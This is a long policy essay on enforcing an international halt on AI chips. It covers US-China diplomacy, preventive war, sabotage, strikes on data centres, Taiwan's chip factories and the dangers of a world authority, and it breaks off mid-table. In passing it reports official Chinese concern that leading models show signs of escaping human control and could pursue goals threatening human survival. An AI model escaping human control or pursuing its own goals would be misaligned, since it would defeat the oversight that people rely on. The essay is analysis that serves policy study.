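Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control. Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster published two conditions for talks. China and the United States would first have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The United States would also have to show that any rules bound its own companies, for instance by letting outsiders audit those companies. The broadcaster raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps joint regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

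In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026) warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in a Chinese publication this authoritative. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

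The essay's proposals, which the journal's website, 求是网, also published as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), include red lines and better systems for warning of danger, but not a slowdown. They recommend building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Under the proposals, each sovereign state should choose the form of AI governance that suits it, and nobody should impose a single model of regulation. A supranational authority over chips would be hard to reconcile with that principle, and a world government would be impossible to reconcile with it.

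The essay also blames repeated American export controls for the loss of trust between the great powers. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI that may run out of control?") (钟言, 2026), another commentary on the same website, treated the Hugging Face attack as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety. It insisted on governing AI faster while developing it, rather than refusing to develop it.

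Chinese and American officials can therefore agree that AI might escape control but disagree about the remedy. Amodei regards export controls as part of a safe slowdown, while *Qiushi* describes them as an obstacle to cooperation.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two leaders met three times between May and November.

| Meeting | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| China, May | To hold talks on AI between the two governments | What the talks should achieve |
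| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must tell the other |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent, and "joint guardrails", according to Trump | How either would work |

The source for the May agreement is a Chinese government statement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments published matching descriptions of the September result, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. But the text sets no limits, and Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

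The November understanding is less firm. China's short published account of the meeting adds little detail, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military promise would work. A Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes Bessent as saying that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why the two countries could agree to it. Keeping a person involved in launching a major attack doesn't set either country back in the race, whereas a halt on chips would.

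Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The Cold War offers a modest reason for hope, because the United States and the Soviet Union too began with a way to avoid accidents. They set up their hotline in 1963 and signed the first SALT agreements nine years later. But if AI keeps improving at its present speed, a nine-year wait would be far too long for a halt to prevent the harms its supporters fear. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

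### Whether China needs a deal

A government that expects to be stronger later has less reason to accept limits today. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They pointed to China's AI partnerships with 28 countries, formed in July, and predicted that further American controls would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined that Xi would likely answer a request to slow down by saying that if Americans are worried their AI is out of control, they should do something about it.

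China's behaviour in the chip market gives this argument some support. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States allows them to buy, because China is trying to build its own industry. But he put China's chipmakers "probably many years behind". If both governments think that time is on their side, neither will concede much to get a deal.

Even a confident government can fear an accident. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party, whose first concern is to stay in power, probably sees the greatest danger in an American company releasing an uncontrollable model under pressure from investors. If so, China has a strong interest in slowing the United States, whether or not it expects to overtake it. China would also gain from a halt that bound American companies, since they are adding far more chips than Chinese companies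 are. It might accept inspections in return if the agreement did not leave it permanently behind.

The hard part would be setting the terms. A halt at present levels would leave the United States with several times as many chips as China, and Chinese leaders would probably see it as another form of export control. Negotiators could let China go on adding chips until the two countries were equal, but by Gan's reasoning, equality would make the agreement harder to keep. The same equations imply that if both countries had the same amount of compute and it stopped growing, a follower six months behind could catch up in about 5.1 months. That is less than the 6.89 months the example requires, so the agreement would fail from the start unless monitoring became cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the example would require only 3.45 months.

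Cheaper and less intrusive verification would make fair terms safer and reduce what each country has to reveal. Governments could pay to develop it now without agreeing on anything else.

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt on AI hardware, and little in the record of 2026 suggests that either is about to. If their reluctance defeated a treaty, it would also prevent them from joining a world government, because a state that refuses to let a rival count its chips will not voluntarily submit to a world government with an army. Without the two countries' consent, a halt would have to be imposed on them by force.

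## How enforcing a halt could lead to war

A halt could lead to fighting even if the United States and China both agreed to it. Another government might refuse to join, or might join and then train a forbidden model in secret. The others would then have to decide whether to cut off its trade, sabotage its AI projects or bomb a suspected site. Governments could also fight over the factories that make AI chips, especially those in Taiwan. In each case, the main danger is that a government uses force because it expects to be weaker if it waits.

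### The commitment problem

War is so destructive that two governments should normally be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon identified the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A settlement may suit both sides today, but if one of them will soon be strong enough to demand more, it cannot credibly promise not to. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war in this way even when neither side is mistaken about the other's strength. The result is a preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

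Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total present value is 10. War would settle the dispute for good and reduce each side's payoff by 2. A state with a 70 per cent chance of winning now can expect a payoff of (0.7 × 10) − 2, or 5, from war.

Its rival is developing AI that will cut that chance to 30 per cent in the next period. Today the rival can offer at most everything in dispute this period, which is worth 1. The model assumes that once the rival is stronger, it will concede only what the weaker state could win by fighting, which is (0.3 × 10) − 2, or 1. That future concession is worth 0.9 today, so the best available peace is worth 1.9 to the state. This is less than it expects from war, so it attacks. The rival expects to get only 1 from the war and would promise more to avoid it, but it would have no reason to keep the promise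 later.

| Chance of winning next period | Value of the best peace | Value of war now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent (no change) | 5.5 | 5 | Peace |
| 65 per cent | 5.05 | 5 | Peace |
| 60 per cent | 4.6 | 5 | War |
| 30 per cent | 1.9 | 5 | War |

In this example, a fall of about six percentage points in a government's chance of winning, within one period, is enough to cause war. The risk of a larger fall can also be enough. If the government thought that the rival's project would either cut its chance of winning to 30 per cent or change nothing, it would do better to attack once it judged the project more than about 14 per cent likely to succeed.

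The prospect of greater damage from war could keep the peace. If the damage to the state exceeded 6, as it surely would in a nuclear war, the state would be better off taking the 1 on offer today, even if it got nothing afterwards.

A credible promise to the weaker state would also prevent war. In the example, promising it 45 per cent of the stake in every later period would be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Reassuring a government that felt certain the United States would abuse its power would be hard and might take technical breakthroughs. A government that was only worried might be easier to reassure.

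A successful halt weakens the motive for preventive war because it slows the shift in power. But if the main chip-producing countries imposed a halt without China, power would start shifting towards China, and the United States would have a reason to attack Chinese chip factories before it lost its lead.

### Economic pressure and retaliation

A coalition would probably begin by refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to a country that had not joined the halt, and then restrict other trade. Its members would fear that the country might suddenly pull ahead in AI. The country, fearing that it would be left permanently behind, could retaliate by withholding materials, as China has done in response to American export controls.

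Economic pressure has led to war before. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about 80 per cent of its oil from America and had perhaps two years' supply in storage. Its leaders decided to fight while the navy still had fuel, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

A chip embargo would create less urgency than the oil embargo on Japan did, because computing does not use up chips the way ships use up fuel. The target's data centres would keep running for years, and its armed forces could still move. Its leaders would feel the same pressure as Japan's only if they believed that falling behind in AI would soon leave them defenceless. Enforcing the embargo at sea could be more dangerous than the embargo itself, because a coalition that searched ships for smuggled chips would risk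 a clash between navies.

The coalition could reduce these risks by saying in advance exactly what would end the embargo. As Scher and colleagues suggest, it could also offer the target access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining the halt.

### Sabotage and mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments that found trade restrictions too slow might turn to sabotage. A saboteur could corrupt the data used to train a model, or write malware that damages chips. Choussat and Khoja regard sabotage as a fallback if a country refuses to admit inspectors, but they warn that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict.

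The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Before researchers discovered it in 2010, it wrecked about 1,000 of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. No war followed, but Iran replaced the machines, and American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacking dozens of American banks and other companies.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. Those rivals might start with secret cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The three authors think great powers are already in this position, because large data centres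 are easy to damage. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This arrangement needs no world authority or treaty, but each government would have to judge for itself when a rival had gone too far. A state might see an ordinary training run as a bid for dominance, or notice a real bid only after it had succeeded. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the idea of great powers threatening to attack one another to control AI, and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

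Sabotage itself is also hard to deter. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller examines the problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The possible targets he lists include laboratories, chip factories, power stations, models and researchers. A threat of retaliation works poorly when the victim cannot prove who was responsible. Good defences may not deter an attacker either, because some attacks need so few resources that they are worth trying even with a small chance of success.

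An accidental failure could also look like an attack. If a fire destroyed a data centre during a dispute, its owner might blame the rival and retaliate. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could help if each side used it to ask about suspicious failures before responding.

Stronger defences would have mixed effects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient without restricting the pace of AI. A surprise attack would do less damage to a resilient industry, so its government could wait for better evidence before acting. But the same defences would also protect a country that was breaking a halt, and its rivals might then have to use missiles where malware could otherwise have been enough.

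### Authorising strikes on data centres

The most widely quoted call for military enforcement is a 2023 essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs. He later said he had not meant that anyone should use nuclear weapons first against a country that refused to join the ban.

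He believes that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. If he is right, even a terrible war would be a smaller disaster. And if everyone believed the threat, it might never have to be carried out. But a government that doubts the danger would see such a strike as aggression and would decide how to respond on that basis.

Article XII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would let any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The target could be a member, a non-member or a state that has lawfully left the treaty. The actions could include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

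The draft includes rules meant to keep the fighting limited. Except in an emergency, members would have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before attacking. An attacker could not use the strike to take territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security allowed, it would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Members would promise not to retaliate against measured actions that followed these rules. To settle doubts before anyone attacked, a 15-member council could vote by majority to order an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

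These limits depend heavily on the target's trust. A government that detected approaching missiles could not be sure they were aimed at a data centre rather than its military headquarters. Non-members would not have promised to hold back, and a member under attack might break its promise.

The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A large data centre could pass the main limit within minutes. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the council would review it only afterwards, so one member could bomb a site that another considered harmless.

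Article XII bases the right to strike on self-defence under the UN Charter. But the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Israel made a similar argument after it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

The reactor, called Osirak, stood near Baghdad and was not yet operating when Israeli aircraft destroyed it. The raid killed eleven people and did not lead to war between Israel and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran. But the raid may not have slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb for long. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme, although it forced his scientists onto a slower technical route. By the 1991 Gulf War, the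 programme was large, and outsiders had not realised how far it had advanced.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that wrong evidence about a weapons programme can lead to war. The American and British governments said that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes. American officials said the tubes were for enriching uranium, but Iraq was using them to make rockets. Two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA reported that UN inspectors in Iraq had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. More than 100,000 civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

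AI chips would be even easier to misjudge than the aluminium tubes that the United States mistook for centrifuge parts before invading Iraq, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one for customers. Inspectors could have prevented the mistake in Iraq only if the governments planning to invade had been willing to believe them.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States bombed three of the sites nine days later. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by one to two years, while American intelligence analysts had initially estimated a delay of months. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day.

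But the first round of fighting, though limited, did not settle the dispute. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again on a larger scale, and Iran fired missiles and drones at several Gulf states. The Iranian attacks are why the Emirates are rethinking the data centre project that includes Stargate UAE.

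Under a hardware halt, an attack on a data centre might delay a violator for longer, because the violator could not buy new chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them. But the attack would not destroy a model if its owner had hidden a copy elsewhere.

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so their attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre today would be far more dangerous than in any of these cases.

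### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to make enforcement less bloody by placing each country's new data centres within its rival's reach, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this. New American chips could need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips a code from the United States. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, beside China, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize or wreck its rival's nearby sites, whereas China would have to fire missiles to destroy a data centre outside Washington.

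A halt is meant to undo the build-up of chips that Plan A allows. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's figures to show how that build-up would speed up an intelligence explosion. The world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that needed several days to confirm a violation and decide what to do could act too late.

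Forethought's main objection is that the comparison with nuclear weapons supports the opposite conclusion. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would attack in return. If the United States broke Plan A, China would know that destroying American data centres would lead to the loss of its own, so fear of retaliation would deter it from enforcing the deal. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild.

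*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. A government could also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might start the destruction just to weaken its rival. Forethought's figures suggest the United States could be tempted too. In Plan A's 2040, China has more than half as much compute as the United States, but if only the chips in protected storage survived, China would have a tenth as much.

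Kokotajlo replies that the cost is deliberately high so that governments won't use the threat in a quarrel over tariffs, and would destroy the chips only to prevent something they feared even more. He accepts that a country might race ahead, betting that its rival won't carry out the threat, but argues that the rival would hesitate only if it thought things would probably turn out well. Even then, he says, the world would have gained several years to study the danger.

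His answer deals well with minor disputes but is less convincing when one country would lose much more than the other, or when leaders have only hours to decide. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres of a country that broke the treaty, without human approval. Automatic strikes would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy before anyone could intervene. They would also contradict Trump and Xi's reported agreement in Shenzhen on keeping people involved in military decisions.

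A hardware halt would avoid much of this danger. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement failed, countries would not have a huge stock of new chips with which to resume the race. Governments could allow more hardware later if doing so proved safe, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy valuable property to change course. Kokotajlo said he would be "very happy" with such a version, although he pointed out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that extra chips could make safer but less efficient kinds of AI possible.

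### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan has the world's most important chip factories and is the subject of one of the world's most dangerous territorial disputes. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether it would fight to defend it. Astral Codex Ten underplays China's claim when it calls control of the chip supply easy on the grounds that the factories are all in the United States, China or their "client states".

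If a coalition used Taiwan's factories to supply itself while denying chips to China, Chinese leaders might blockade or invade the island to end their disadvantage. They would be unlikely to capture a working industry, because the factories need parts, chemicals and engineers from several countries, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. But China could still stop the chips from reaching the United States. The United States might also destroy the factories during an invasion, for fear that China would learn to run them.

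A halt on all production of AI chips would reduce this danger. Neither power would gain an AI advantage by seizing or blockading factories that had stopped making the chips, unless it planned to restart them. But some people think the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island, because a war there would hurt so many countries. A halt would weaken that protection a little, although TSMC would still make processors for phones and many other products.

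A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and destroy a working agreement. Mueller notes that either power might then attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or weaken its economy. Moving some chip production to other countries would make Taiwan a less valuable target, but it might give the United States less reason to defend the island. Negotiators could at least keep the agreement separate from the dispute over sovereignty, as the IAEA does when it inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants.

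### The risk of war in a race

An unrestrained race could also lead to a preventive attack. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that racing greatly increases the chance of a large war. A country could win the race only by building very powerful AI and then stopping others from doing the same, and its rivals would treat that as a threat to their existence.

Research at RAND suggests that the danger is real but small. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. They judged war unlikely, but thought it more likely to start because a country with AGI wanted to keep its monopoly than because another country wanted to prevent one.

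Mueller gives one reason why a country that was behind in AI might not attack. China may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. If so, bombing American laboratories would destroy the work that China's spies were trying to steal.

Nuclear weapons are another reason for restraint. Fearon argues in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal or block every missile. He adds that even a much richer and better-armed state could not safely invade China or the United States. If he is right, losing the race would be less disastrous than many people fear, and countries would have less reason to go to war over it.

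However, governments act on their fears even when those fears are mistaken. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state would feel strong pressure to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war. But it points out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and suggests that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

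A halt could make war less likely in some ways and more likely in others. It would slow the shift in power that gives states a reason to attack, and inspectors would give governments facts in place of some rumours. But leaders who had signed a treaty because they feared superintelligence would no longer dismiss it as science fiction, so they would react more strongly to a violation. A coalition that kept its own chips while denying them to others would also be defending a monopoly, like the country in RAND's more dangerous scenario.

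Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might shorten this period. A halt would prolong it, possibly for decades. Inspections would reduce the uncertainty, but they would have to keep working for as long as the halt lasted.

A small yearly risk of war can add up to a large one. In an invented example, a race with a 4 per cent chance of war each year would carry a total chance of about 18 per cent over five years. A halt with a 1 per cent chance each year would take twenty years to reach the same total. A short halt could therefore be much safer than a race, even if one lasting decades was not. This comparison leaves out the danger after a race ends, when the winner might attack others or lose control of its AI.

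The risk under a halt also depends on who decides to use force. If every government can act on its own evidence, one mistaken or dishonest government can start a war. An international body with sole power to order an attack could demand better proof, but the United States and China would have to trust it with that power.

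## The dangers of the world authority itself

A body that could order attacks on great powers and carry them out with its own forces would be a world government in the strict sense, and states would have to create it and then live under it.

### Why states would not found it by consent

A government that signs a treaty keeps its army and a right to withdraw. If the other side cheats, or uses inspections to spy, the government can stop cooperating and defend itself. A world government would remove both protections, so a government that rejects a treaty for fear of being cheated or spied on has even more reason to reject a world government.

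A government might reject a treaty only because nobody could enforce it, and prefer a world authority strong enough to bind its rivals too. But that government would have to give up its weapons before it knew how the authority would treat it. Suppose the United States and China agreed to transfer their forces to the authority in ten yearly steps. After the eighth step, whichever country had more influence over the authority's commanders could break its promises, and the other would have few forces left to resist with. Both governments can foresee this, so neither has much reason to take the first step.

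States sometimes unite peacefully, but slowly. European governments have pooled many powers since 1952 but still keep their own armies. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), expects a world government to emerge democratically or not at all, probably over a few centuries. People who want a halt within years can't wait that long, and the faster way is to threaten the states that refuse.

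### Bertrand Russell's threat of war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, supported such a threat after 1945. He thought inspections might stop countries from making atomic bombs in peacetime but not in wartime. According to The Spectator (1947), he concluded that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could do that.

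In October 1945 Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, by Blitz, quotes him as adding, "A casus belli would not be difficult to find." Yet in the same 1945 article Russell called the scheme utopian, because the United States would have to surrender its absolute sovereignty.

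*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) traces how Russell's position changed. In December 1947 Russell told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." He thought Russia would probably give way. By May 1948 the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan and communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia. Russell endorsed the threat again in a private letter to an American, Walter Marseille, but now wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

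Perkins calls this a conditional form of preventive war, while Blitz calls it a conditional threat intended to prevent war. In a later reply, Perkins says he doesn't mind which label people use, since he and Blitz largely agree on what Russell urged. The distinction matters morally, because someone who expects a threat to succeed is not asking for a war. It matters less to a government that takes the advice because, as Russell told the BBC in 1959, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

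Russell's later accounts are unreliable. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published Russell's letter to him the next year, and in 1959 Russell said the charge was "entirely true" and that he did not repent. In his autobiography he explained that he had forgotten his 1948 statements and had thought Russia very likely to yield. Perkins finds this hard to accept, because Russell had publicly admitted in 1951 that he once hoped threats would work, and had predicted in the letter to Marseille that they would not. Perkins thinks the early denials were mostly accurate, since Russell had never called for an immediate, unconditional attack, but suspects that he later obscured the record to draw attention away from the letter.

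Many people at the time ignored the conditions Russell attached. Bone recounts that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements "on the desirability of a preventive war". A government facing such a threat could easily make the same mistake and prepare to strike first.

The United States never issued the ultimatum, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have yielded. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down without losing prestige. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 ended any prospect of a short, one-sided war. The two blocs then avoided the great war that Russell had expected, even though no world government was formed.

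A country ahead in AI might reason as Russell did and try to impose a world authority before its rival caught up. But Russell's plan depended on only one side having nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so an ultimatum from either would put both in danger.

### Fighting over the permitted chips

A world authority would decide who could own AI chips, and perhaps what they could do with them. A halt would make chips scarcer, so each allocation would be worth more. If AI came to do much of the world's work, a government that gained control of the authority could supply its own industries and armed forces while denying computing power to those of other countries.

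An authority that approved computations would have some power over nearly every kind of work, because hospitals, banks, armies and laboratories use AI chips directly, and nobody has found a technical way to block only the dangerous computations while leaving all other users their privacy and freedom. Defenders of strict controls often cite uranium, which governments have regulated for decades, but uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor a power station without watching anyone who uses its electricity. An authority that only counted chips would have much less power than one that approved computations, although its caps would still affect how fast economies grew.

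Members could capture the authority without a coup. If three blocs had equal votes and each received a third of the permitted compute, two of them could vote to take half each. The excluded bloc could then win over one of the two by offering it two-thirds and keeping one-third for itself. Some majority could always gain by changing the division. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would also let any member block action against itself.

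The blocs would also compete over who appointed the director, where the largest data centres were built, who guarded them, and who held the codes that kept the chips running. In a crisis, guards loyal to one country could seize a site on its behalf. A bloc that lost these contests could leave a treaty, but under a world government it would have to submit or rebel.

One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that good design can solve the problem. The participant argues that any plan to spread power can be changed slightly so that the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they will always prefer the changed version. A defender of Plan A replied that several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less dangerous than a single dictator. That is a fair defence of an agreement among states that stay independent, but a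 weaker defence of an authority that had disarmed them.

An authority might also outgrow its original purpose. Caplan imagines a global environmental agency that could force reluctant countries to comply. To do its job, it would have to run much of their economic policy, and it could eventually become a full political union. A chip authority could expand in the same way, particularly if it had to control research as well as hardware.

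### Why a world tyranny could last

Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, have so far been fairly short-lived. Caplan argues that this was partly luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was secure even while millions starved. Their regimes changed when their successors no longer wanted to make the sacrifices that total control required.

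In Caplan's view, those successors lost faith largely because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian government can hide the outside world from its officials, as North Korea tries to do, but it then misses new ideas and falls behind its rivals. If it stays open enough to keep up, its future leaders learn that there are better ways to live. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no neighbours to envy or fear and could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

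Caplan thinks that watching the public more closely would do little to prolong such a government, because the real threat comes from secret sceptics within the ruling party. He worries more about technologies that could identify those sceptics, such as brain scans, or that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI might also identify sceptics by searching officials' messages for signs of doubt.

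He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains.

He admits that these figures are guesses, and they rest on very few cases. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. The figures still help show where people disagree. Someone who accepted them, and thought lasting tyranny as bad as extinction, should favour merging all countries into one only if this cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points. Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, could favour a merger on those terms, but someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent could not. An agency that regulated chips and left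 today's countries independent would be much closer to the 0.1 per cent case.

Caplan accepts that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he worries that exaggerated fears could persuade people to unite the world for no good reason. However, he wrote on the blog site Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

A bad world government could do lasting harm without being totalitarian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns, as Bostrom does, that nobody could emigrate from it. It also argues that voters, who already know little about national politics, would know even less about a world government.

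### Whether governments could read everyone's AI use

Plan A would move nearly all AI use into data centres where governments could tap the optical cables and read the traffic as plain text. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this would expose almost everything, since Plan A predicts that the whole economy will run on AI. A business owner asking for advice, an engineer designing a product and a politician planning a campaign would all send their thoughts through machines a government could monitor. Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on private hardware.

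Plan A promises some privacy through "zero data retention", under which a company keeps no record of what its users ask. But it caps fully private consumer services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Services with a weaker, probabilistic form of the promise could use 100 million, and those with no promise could use 100 billion. If all three reached their caps, the fully private services would have about one-millionth of the compute. The critic adds that the plan has elaborate ways to stop countries from abandoning the deal on chips, but nothing comparable to make governments respect privacy.

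In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares chip rules to American controls on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and guard their stocks, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. Chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies, so they should be easier to regulate. He guesses that the rules would make the AI chip industry more burdened than about 95 per cent of American industries, up from about 50 per cent, and that most people would barely notice.

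He also argues that AI companies already watch their users. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities to the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how American agencies can legally buy data that links anonymous social media accounts to real people. Governments can therefore build a surveillance state without any authority over chips.

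Alexander's comparison with the rules on Xanax works well for registering factories, tracking sales and inspecting buildings. Those measures would collect less personal information than the Xanax rules do, because American pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can search. The comparison fails once inspectors monitor what people ask an AI, because those records could show what a person was thinking about and not just which drug they received. Such monitoring would also go further than existing surveillance. An American official who wants someone's AI conversations today generally has to demand them from a company, which can ask for a reason, but a government with direct access could skip that step.

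Better privacy would also make enforcement harder. A defender quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* relies on monitoring to stop secret projects from using the best legal AI systems for forbidden research, and such projects could hide in any private service. Kokotajlo said that Plan A would still work acceptably with a much larger private share and without the ban on open-weight models. He also conceded that, of the plans his group compared, only a complete shutdown was arguably less worrying for surveillance.

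A hardware halt shares much of that advantage for as long as counting chips in large data centres is enough.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The founders could limit the authority's power from the start, but each limit would also help a violator.

| Safeguard | How it limits abuse | How it weakens enforcement |
|---|---|---|
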